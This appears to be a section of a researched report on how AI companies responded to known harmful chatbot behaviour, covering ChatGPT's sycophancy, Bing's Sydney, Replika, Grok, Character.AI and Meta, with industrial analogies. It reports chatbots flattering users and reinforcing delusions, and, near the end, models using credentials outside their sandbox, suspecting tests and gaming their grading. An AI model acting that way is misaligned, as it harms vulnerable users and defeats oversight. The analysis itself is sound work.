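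### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. That October, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from a Stanford lab compared the two models. Nina Vasan, the lab's director, said GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

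Some users hated the change because they found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026.

By this point OpenAI knew even more than it had when it restored GG. Psychiatric Times (2025) quotes the company's admission, also from August, that ChatGPT had been "too agreeable, sometimes saying what sounded nice instead of what was actually helpful". OpenAI also acknowledged that the chatbot had failed to recognise signs of delusion and emotional dependence. A safer model was already in use, and the people asking for the old one were customers who might have cancelled their subscriptions.

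There was a humane argument for bringing GPT-4o back. Replika's users had been distraught when their companions changed, and OpenAI had reason to expect the same of people attached to GPT-4o. The exposure was also smaller than with GG, since people now had to choose the older model instead of getting it by default. But the users most determined to get GPT-4o back probably included many of those it was worst for, and someone experiencing a delusion is badly placed to judge the chatbot that reinforces it. Concern about a sudden loss would justify a short transition with warnings and a fixed end date, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the model available for six months.

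### How many people were at risk?

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team under Johannes Heidecke analysed a sample of conversations, and the company published the results in October 2025. In a given week, 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people at 800 million weekly users. Another 0.15 per cent, or 1.2 million, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". OpenAI also found explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of 0.15 per cent of users, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

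These figures do not estimate how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many people have psychotic symptoms or suicidal thoughts that no chatbot contributed to, and some may tell ChatGPT about them because they have no one else to tell. The signs are also not diagnoses, and when a condition is this rare, even a small error rate distorts the total. If software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent.

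In other ways the figures may be too low. OpenAI took its sample after it had replaced GPT-4o, so the figures are weak evidence about the spring and summer, when GG was in use. They also cover only one week. Over a year, the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania could range from 0.07 per cent, if they are the same people every week, to about 3.6 per cent, if they are different people each week. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the danger, because studies suggest that between 5 and 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking.

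Bauschard's *OpenAI Just Told Us How Much They Know About All of US* quotes another OpenAI estimate, that 0.01 per cent of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is one message in 10,000, so staff who read a few hundred conversations before a launch could easily see none.

### Code Orange

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees with access to the message said he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so this meant adding at least ten million.

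In the middle of that month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users would be able to choose a personality, and verified adults would be allowed to have erotic conversations, which reversed the rule OpenAI had made after Replika. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, though it would have been more prudent to ask them before the announcement.

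Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was trying to help users "thrive and reach their goals". She said it paid attention to whether people returned because that showed ChatGPT was useful. But OpenAI's own study had linked the heaviest use with the worst outcomes.

The Code Orange message shows that Turley, who ran ChatGPT, believed the company was losing users because of the safer model, and that staff had a numerical target to meet while they prepared the next model. It does not prove that OpenAI gave up safety for growth. As the employees described the message, Turley did not tell anyone to make ChatGPT more flattering.

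### Did OpenAI keep its promise to block launches?

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major model. Since October 2025, these cards have included tests for mental health, which cover delusions, psychosis and mania, and for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Each score is the share of the model's answers that comply with OpenAI's policy. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

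OpenAI applied the new tests to the GPT-5 model it had been running in August. The model complied only 27 per cent of the time on mental health and 51 per cent on emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). An update on 3 October, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, raised both scores above 90 per cent. OpenAI had said publicly in May that its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process, and this was still the case when it launched GPT-5 three months later.

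The table gives the previous model's score, then the new model's, as percentages. OpenAI has changed its tests over time, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Release | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | 27.3 → 92.6 | 50.7 → 97.6 | 87.4 → 93.3 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 94.4 → 88.3 | 98.6 → 94.5 | 89.3 → 90.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 83.2 → 100 | 94.5 → 95.2 | 84.5 → 92.0 |
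| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | 100 → 98.5 | 95.2 → 99.2 | 92.0 → 91.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 100 → 99.9 | 99.5 → 96.3 | 92.4 → 91.3 |

GPT-5.1 Instant is the clearest test of the promise. OpenAI released it within weeks of the Code Orange message and described it as "more conversational" than the model it replaced. In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the new model did slightly worse on both mental health and emotional reliance. "Slightly" understates the change. On the difficult conversations, the share of answers that broke the mental health policy more than doubled, from 5.6 to 11.7 per cent, and the share that broke the emotional reliance policy rose from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. Some of that could be noise, since OpenAI's two cards give the October model scores that differ by one or two percentage points on the same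 tests, but both increases were larger than that.

OpenAI said the tests were close to a worst case. In its A/B test on real users, GPT-5.1 Instant appeared slightly better than its predecessor on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had low confidence in both results because bad responses are rare and its A/B tests were small. It promised to keep measuring after the launch.

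OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 even though indirect measurements pointed to a problem and an A/B test could not rule it out. In May it had said that measurements like these could stop a launch. That need not mean that every drop in a score must stop one, and GPT-5.1 Instant still did far better than the August model. But a promise to block launches means little without a threshold, and OpenAI's cards do not state one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether GPT-5.1 met a threshold set in advance or whether OpenAI looked at the scores and judged them acceptable.

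OpenAI could have kept the October model as the default until it had fixed the regression. No public document so far connects its choice to the growth target, though the timing is suspicious. The lapse was at least brief, since OpenAI released GPT-5.2 a month later. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that the company claimed better scores for GPT-5.2 on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health.

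OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) disclosed another regression. The model did worse than GPT-5.2 on self-harm, both in simulated long conversations and in the ordinary test, where compliance fell from 92.3 to 89.5 per cent. OpenAI had seen no increase in bad responses about self-harm among real users. It launched the model and said it would investigate why the results disagreed. OpenAI had described the same kind of conflict in May 2025, when one kind of test pointed to a problem but A/B trials looked good.

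OpenAI's test for emotional reliance could not confirm a sevenfold rise in failures with GPT-5.5 Instant, so it was not much of a barrier to launch. The failure rate rose from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the rise was not statistically significant and that there was no worsening among real users. With 200 independent answers from each model, those rates would mean about one failure against seven, which could just about be chance. With 1,000 independent answers each, they would mean five against 37, a gap too large to put down to chance. OpenAI must therefore be using a small test, or one in which many answers come from the same few conversations.

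OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It may well run them, but its cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant report no sycophancy score. A model could get a perfect score on mental health tests and still tell all its users that their business plans were brilliant. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that the GPT-5.1 card gave almost no detail about its tests beyond names such as "mental health".

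Still, OpenAI now measures and publishes things that it did not measure in April 2025, and these criticisms are possible only because it does. The scores above describe the first year of the promise, not the current ChatGPT, because OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models, which have separate cards on its *Deployment safety* page.

### Who reads the distressing chats?

OpenAI began searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm in 2025, and added alerts for parents whose children indicate plans to hurt themselves. Reports from late 2026 suggest that both measures have had problems. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. In October, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered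 a report that the parental alerts had not worked as intended. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT at about the same time.

OpenAI has a privacy reason for keeping the group small. In a post about protecting users' privacy, it wrote that it planned to detect safety problems automatically and that only critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might ever reach a "small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". People tell ChatGPT things they would tell nobody else, and few would want a large staff reading them. Privacy is a good reason to limit how many conversations reviewers see. But if the team is falling behind on those that software has already judged urgent, OpenAI could hire more reviewers without selecting any more chats for review.

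David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned that autumn and criticised the method of releasing products and repairing them afterwards, which OpenAI calls "iterative deployment". He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that these were growing as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's examples included a breach of another company's systems by OpenAI's AI agents, which has little to do with flattery. But OpenAI had defended the same method in its post about HH, arguing that no set of tests would catch everything and that real use helps it find the rest. Users exposed the fault in HH within two days because the flattery was absurd and they posted it online.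 People caught up in a delusion rarely report it, and OpenAI did not publish a count of them until October.

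## How have other AI companies handled harmful behaviour found in their models?

OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within days of users mocking it online. Other AI companies have tended to act soon after outsiders noticed a problem, even when testers or staff had reported it months earlier. Their changes often left the behaviour partly in place. For instance, Microsoft shortened its chatbot's conversations, and xAI first responded to large numbers of fake sexual images by charging for the tool that made them.

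### Bing's long conversations

In early February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. As Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it was in love with him and that he was "not happily married".

Microsoft had already noticed problems in long chats, which it described in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week. The post reported that engagement was up and that 71 per cent of ratings on the AI's answers were positive. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or drift into a tone nobody had designed. Microsoft thought the model was copying the user's tone and losing track of which question it was answering, and it considered adding a button to start afresh. Roose's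 conversation appeared the day after the post, and a day later Microsoft limited everyone to five exchanges per session and 50 a day.

The cap was a mitigation, since it left the model unchanged and kept users away from the conditions in which the model misbehaved. It was much stricter than Microsoft's diagnosis required. The company argued that the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is little help in judging who was affected, because a conversation of 12 messages would also have hit the limit.

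Users complained, and Microsoft soon allowed six exchanges and said it intended to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reports that the limit was 20 per session by 25 March. Microsoft had first seen trouble in chats shorter than that, although it had been working on the model in the meantime.

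It is hard to say how much the cap reduced use of the chatbot. Microsoft announced in a March post, *The New Bing and Edge*, that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. Only a little over a million people were in the preview, so the total could have grown even if many of them had lost interest in the chatbot.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But Microsoft had been testing an earlier Sydney on the public in India since late 2020. In November 2022 a user there, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it allegedly replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine. Willison (2023), who found an archived copy of the thread, thought they showed the same misbehaviour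 that appeared in February.

One forum complaint doesn't prove that the people launching Bing knew about the problem. Ben Schmidt, a data designer who spotted the thread, observed that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on, which suggests that the complaint never reached the right team. OpenAI's warning is stronger evidence. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, says OpenAI urged Microsoft to slow down because an inadequately trained model could give users strange answers. Microsoft declined to comment. If the report is right, Microsoft had a prediction of the problem from the people who knew the technology best, but no measurement of any harm.

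### Replika's erotic chat

Replika, a companion app that once used OpenAI's model, sold erotic conversation as part of its paid version, and users collected advertisements that had promised it. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, a review of the app's privacy and safety, some users complained that their companions were far too sexually forward and even became aggressive. Because the erotic feature was deliberate, only the unwelcome advances can count as unintended behaviour.

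The Decoder reports that the company had earlier kept romantic conversations because users said they helped with loneliness and sadness. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not verify ages. It threatened a fine of up to €20 million. Within days, users everywhere found their companions refusing sexual conversation. The chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that with more powerful models the company could not make an unfiltered experience "really safe for everyone". That may have been a reason for the change, but the timing suggests that the regulator's order was one too.

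Replika gave users no warning, and some were devastated. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man named Butterworth who, after three years with his chatbot companion, considered himself married to it. One day in February, it began to rebuff him. Some paying customers reported getting refunds.

In late March Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could return to the old version, as reported in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. Motherboard quotes Kuyda telling users that for some of them Replika was "the most supportive relationship you have ever experienced". If Replika had cared only about revenue, it would presumably have offered the old version to new customers too. The cut-off date protected users who were already attached to the old version and kept new users from becoming attached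 to it. But it did not address the two original problems, because a user who joined in January could still be a child or receive aggressive messages.

Replika removed all sexual content from its companions, then restored it for existing customers. A narrower fix would have stopped only the sexual advances that users hadn't invited.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers people publicly on X, Musk's social network. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI added an instruction over the 4 July weekend in 2025 that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

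xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and apologised later in the week. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the company's explanation, which is that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. Engineers looked for the cause by removing instructions and checking whether the behaviour stopped. They blamed three lines, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

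In the statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said these lines had led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to make its answers engaging. Companies rarely admit so plainly that an attempt to hold people's attention caused a harm. Someone at xAI had written that aim into Grok's instructions, whereas Facebook sought engagement through millions of predictions in its feed, and its staff needed experiments to trace the effects.

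The explanation may be incomplete. According to Maginative, Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem by changing the instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If the fault also lay in the underlying model, deleting three lines could not have fully fixed it. Still, xAI acted within a day, and the known disruption was a short suspension of Grok's replies on X. Nothing public suggests that xAI had evidence of this particular behaviour before the update, so the episode looks like carelessness.

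### Grok's sexualised images

xAI had far more warning about Grok's images. The fullest account is by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation based on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Some of these people were anonymous, and the companies did not answer detailed questions.

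From spring 2025, someone who worked on Grok's image generator often saw requests to "undress" a person in a photograph, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time. In June a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views. X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters mostly matched uploads against a database of known illegal images, which would not include a newly edited photograph. xAI's safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms, had two or three members for most of the year.

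Musk was promoting a new engagement metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. xAI also released flirtatious companions, one of which had instructions to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. xAI designed the companions this way deliberately, but fake sexual images of real people broke its rules, which prohibited pornographic likenesses and any sexualisation of children.

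In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them by tagging Grok in a post. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images". Both statements could be true, since an image can sexualise a child without showing nudity.

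The companies' response came in stages:

- On 1 January an xAI employee told a user that the team was looking into tighter guardrails.
- By 9 January, Grok was refusing to make or edit images on X for people without a paid subscription. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app still did it for free.
- On 14 January the company announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still do so in the app.

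Charging for Grok's image generation might have deterred some abusers, because payment makes people easier to trace. But it also meant that xAI earned money from the tool while it could still do the harm. Lawmakers and victims called the limit "insulting" and "not effective", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that still found explicit fakes on Grok's platform.

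A better fix was available. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told CNN that a company can scan an image for a child and make the model more cautious if it finds one. He said such checks slow down answers, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Gold also reports in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* that Musk told staff shortly before the scandal that he was unhappy about restrictions on the image generator. Three senior safety staff announced at about that time that they were leaving.

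Grok's worldwide downloads were 72 per cent higher from 1 to 19 January than over the same dates in December. The scandal made Grok famous and Musk was promoting a new model, so we can't tell how many people came for the images. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) covers a later report that adult material accounted for "well over half" of Grok's traffic. According to Herald Business, the estimate came from two former employees. The adult material includes role-play and pictures of imaginary adults, so a ban on undressing real people would have put only part of that traffic at risk.

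If the former employees' accounts are accurate, this is the clearest case of a chatbot company knowingly keeping a harmful behaviour. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon went further, alleging that Musk's companies stripped out standard safeguards to win users. *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), published by The Record, reports their allegation that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". If the states prove that the companies wanted these images, the case will fall outside the definition, because the harm was deliberate. SpaceX Super Intelligence, as xAI is now called, replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. The response was arguably prompt if measured from late December,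 but not if measured from the staff warnings.

### Chatbots and minors

Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, was popular with teenagers. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The company announced new safety measures at about the same time and later gave under-18s a more restricted model. A year after the lawsuit, it announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025 and limit them to two hours a day until then.

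Character.AI said that news reports and questions from regulators had prompted the ban. It also acknowledged the concern that open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly. A filter can block a sexual or violent message, but it cannot stop a lonely teenager from growing dependent on friendly ones. The company said under-18s were less than a tenth of its users, so it could afford the ban, though it gave up customers who might have stayed for years. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia, so no trial will establish what it knew before her son died.

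Meta's rules for its chatbots are a borderline case. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that an internal document allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. The company confirmed that it was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Meta is more directly responsible than the companies in the other cases because it permitted the behaviour in writing. The document set out what Meta would tolerate, which was not necessarily what it wanted, but the people who approved it could see the danger in the text without running an experiment. The fix was simply to delete the passages and train the chatbots to refuse.

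### The cases side by side

| Case | Who raised it | What the company had beforehand | Time to first change | Response | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 2023 | Testers and journalists | A user's complaint and, reportedly, OpenAI's warning | About 10 days from launch, 12 weeks from the complaint | Limited chat length, then relaxed the limit | No clear loss of users |
| Replika, 2023 | Users and Italy's regulator | Users' complaints | Days from the regulator's order | Removed erotic chat, then restored it for existing users | Distressed users, some refunds |
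| Grok posts, 2025 | X users and xAI staff | No known evidence | 16 hours | Paused replies and removed instructions | Brief suspension |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Staff, then X users and researchers | Repeated staff warnings | About 7 months from the viral June post, under 2 weeks from the late December surge | Charged for the tool on X, then blocked some edits | Unknown; downloads rose |
| Character.AI, 2024–25 | A bereaved family | Unclear | New measures around the time of the lawsuit, ban a year later | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Under a tenth of users affected |
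| Meta's rules, 2025 (boundary case) | Reuters | Its own written permission | On Reuters' inquiry | Deleted the passages | None known |

### Does it take publicity to get a behaviour removed?

In all six cases, the company made its first known change after people outside it had raised the problem. We know about these cases because they became public, so we can't infer from them that companies act only when someone exposes a problem. Suppose a company finds 100 faults before release and quietly fixes 90. Journalists discover the other ten, and the company fixes those too. The public hears only about the fixes that followed exposure, even though the company made 90 of the 100 unprompted.

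Companies sometimes fix harmful behaviour without announcing it. Facebook stopped giving any weight to the angry reaction in 2020, and the public learned of this only through Haugen's leak a year later. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many similar decisions they have made, so these cases are not enough to establish what usually triggers a removal.

The Grok images are the best test of how publicity affects a company's response, because they show how the same fault was handled before and after it became public. Staff had been giving warnings for months, and the companies imposed limits within two weeks of the surge. But the number of images also rose sharply once the tools were part of X, and a company might respond to a larger harm even without press coverage.

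The order of the fixes suggests that publicity mattered more. The companies restricted Grok on X, where everyone could see the images, and left the app open. X was the more urgent place to start, since a fake image posted in reply to a woman's own photograph humiliates her in front of her followers, but that doesn't explain why Americans could still make such images in the app after the second round of limits. The January announcement covered places "where such content is illegal", which suggests that the companies were also thinking about prosecution.

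Publicity can also lead companies to restore a behaviour. Replika restored erotic chat days after Reuters reported on its heartbroken users, Microsoft relaxed its cap after complaints, and OpenAI returned GPT-4o to subscribers who missed it. Companies respond to the people who complain most visibly, who may more often be customers who enjoy a behaviour than people it hurts. Some of the people hurt, such as those whose faces appear in fake images, may never have used the product.

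### Releasing a model and disclosing its faults

Companies disclose some of the faults they find in their own models in system cards and risk reports. In its November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed that in a small share of tests the model still used files or credentials from outside the restricted environment it was supposed to stay in, but rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Anthropic also reported that the model was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

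Google disclosed in its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon that the model had in rare cases tried to game its grading during training, but had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. Google also described a training mistake that made a model mention its shortcuts less often, though not necessarily take fewer of them, so a company that judged the model by what it wrote would have believed it had fixed the problem.

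These companies released models knowing that some unwanted behaviour remained, so they meet the definition's evidence condition. But the definition also requires that the behaviour harm someone, and a lapse in a test environment may not. The reports also don't show that a complete fix existed or that Anthropic or Google rejected one because of its cost. They justify release by arguing that the remaining risk is small. Outsiders can at least dispute that judgement, but they couldn't do the same for Grok's image tools before the scandal because xAI's staff gave their warnings in private.

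Public risk reports are less useful when a company chooses to leave out its AI system. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and X has published three annual reports. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of them assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the law required X to assess Grok because Grok is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. The European Commission is investigating, and its decision will affect whether other platforms can leave their chatbots out of their reports.

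## Why do companies leave a known harm in place?

Staff at Facebook, Instagram and xAI identified harms long before their companies acted on them. Research on organisations and older industrial disasters suggests several reasons for such delays, most of which can arise without anyone deciding that hurting people is acceptable.

### Usage is easier to measure than harm

Managers deciding whether to adopt a fix often have a figure for its cost but only a description of its benefit. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, staff could estimate the lost revenue but said the case for launching was a judgement call.

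Even when staff can count the people affected, the company may have no rule for how many is too many. Tech Policy Press describes an exchange at Meta about people who spent more than 30 hours a week on Instagram. One person said this sounded like a lot. The researcher replied that it was a judgement call whether the group, about a million people, was big enough to justify a response. Managers can use a growth target to judge how bad it would be to lose a million users, but without a similar limit on harm, they have no standard for judging how bad it is to have a million compulsive users.

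Narayanan, the state's algorithms expert in the New Mexico case, told the First Judicial District Court that very short experiments were common practice at Meta. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told US senators in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that the company splits product decisions into tiny pieces, measures each over a short period and chooses whatever raises engagement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each launch makes some harm 2 per cent more common, too little for a trial to detect. After 35 launches the harm would have doubled without any trial detecting an increase. A company can detect this by keeping a small group of users on the old version for a year and comparing them with everyone else.

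### Who has to prove their case?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the rocket joints too stiff to hold back hot gas. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, rather than having to prove it was safe, as they normally did.

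The engineers' case looked weak partly because they concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, some of which had taken off in warm weather. Including the undamaged flights would have made the pattern much clearer. All four launches below 65°F had O-ring damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. NASA and Thiokol had this information, but nobody compiled it in the few hours available.

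Mark Zuckerberg set a similar standard for Instagram's cosmetic filters, which critics said promoted plastic surgery. In a deposition shown to the New Mexico jury, he said he was reluctant to restrict how people express themselves and did not consider the "anecdotal examples" he was given "clear evidence" of harm (Fortune, 2026). Freedom of expression is a good reason to want some evidence before banning a filter. But a manager who waits for near certainty gives no weight to harms that are merely likely. For example, a manager who acts only on 95 per cent certainty would ignore a 60 per cent chance that a launch will hurt 10,000 people, even though such a launch would hurt 6,000 people on average.

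The standard is also one-sided if the company doesn't apply it to benefits. OpenAI had good trial results for the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025, and the only evidence against it was testers' unease. Nobody had to show that users who liked the new version were better off with it.

### How a fault comes to look normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examines why NASA kept flying the space shuttle with O-rings it knew were being damaged. She traces the problem to the second shuttle flight, in 1981, when hot gas eroded an O-ring that was not supposed to erode at all. Engineers investigated, found what they thought was the cause and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety. When later flights came back with more damage, they raised the amount they considered acceptable. Each safe return seemed to confirm that they were right. Vaughan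 calls this the "normalization of deviance".

Vaughan argues that NASA's managers were under pressure but followed the agency's procedures and thought the risk was acceptable. She rejects the widespread view that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. An organisation can therefore have years of evidence of a danger in its files and treat it as evidence of safety.

At General Motors, the fault in the Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch came to look normal in a different way. NASA's engineers always knew that the O-rings were critical to safety, but GM's engineers classed the stalling it caused as a matter of "customer convenience" (quoted in Jennings and Trautman, *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, 2016). Anton Valukas, who led GM's inquiry, concluded that this label directly reduced the urgency of the response, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from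 hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). But in 2005 a GM employee wrote "I'm thinking big recall" to engineers and managers after the employee's car hit a pothole and shut off at 45 mph.

A/B tests can make a fault look normal. If a new version of a chatbot flatters users as much as the current one, the test shows no difference, and the company then judges later versions against that level of flattery. When OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic update, it went back to an earlier version that its chief executive had also called sycophantic.

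### Who makes the decision?

Staff who study harm often have no power to stop it. *These Researchers Are Trying to Keep Facebook Users From Feeling Depressed* (Abril, 2019) describes a team of a few dozen researchers who studied loneliness, low self-worth and excessive use. They could suggest changes, but Facebook's leaders decided whether to adopt them. The team's main success was helping to persuade Facebook to change the News Feed in 2018. Facebook was also worried at the time that people were interacting less, so this doesn't show that the researchers could get their advice adopted when it conflicted with growth.

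Sattizahn says Meta's safety teams were consistently underfunded, and argues that companies should not judge safety staff by engagement metrics or hold them to short deadlines. A product manager whose bonus depends on daily users has a reason to doubt a finding if acting on it would reduce that number. But letting a safety team decide would create the opposite bias. Its members would take the blame for any harm and get no credit for a useful feature, so they would probably block too much.

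Someone responsible for both should make the decision, and at Meta such a person already made the largest ones. A former employee quoted in *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* said that nothing with Project Daisy's implications for advertising revenue would go ahead without approval from the senior team, and from Zuckerberg in particular. Zuckerberg also would not extend a change to Facebook's ranking if it reduced engagement by much. The power of growth teams may explain why many small fixes fail, but it can't explain decisions that the chief executive made himself.

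### Divided responsibility at General Motors

At GM, by contrast, many groups handled the ignition switch, but none took charge of fixing it. Some employees knew that the Cobalt stalled and others knew that its airbags failed, but for years nobody connected the two. Valukas's report, as Jennings and Trautman quote it, concluded, "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility." He blamed "byzantine committee structures", among other failings.

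GM's staff had names for these habits. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed outwards at others to show that the job was someone else's (Atlanta Black Star, *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*). In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then left with no intention of carrying it out (The Vindicator, *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*).

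Divided responsibility also protects senior people. At a hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Diana DeGette complained that Valukas had not identified anyone in high leadership as responsible for the failures. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had previously run product development, and DeGette said at least one executive working on the switch had reported directly to Barra. Barra may well not have known about the switch, but as DeGette argued, her not knowing is as much a criticism of how senior managers ran the company as a defence of them.

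### Will rivals take the users?

A company that makes its product less absorbing may lose users to a competitor that doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two apps each earn $100 million with endless scroll. If only one removes it, that app earns $90 million and its rival earns $108 million. If both remove it, each earns $98 million. Each company earns $10 million more by keeping the feature, whatever the other does. So both keep it, even though removing it together would cost each only $2 million.

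An A/B test measures what happens when one company changes and its rivals do not, so it can't show what would happen if they all changed. A company might oppose a fix if it had to act alone but accept a law that applied to everyone. Instagram faced real competitive pressure, as did OpenAI when it declared its Code Orange. But competition doesn't explain why a company would refuse a fix that its own tests showed had almost no downside.

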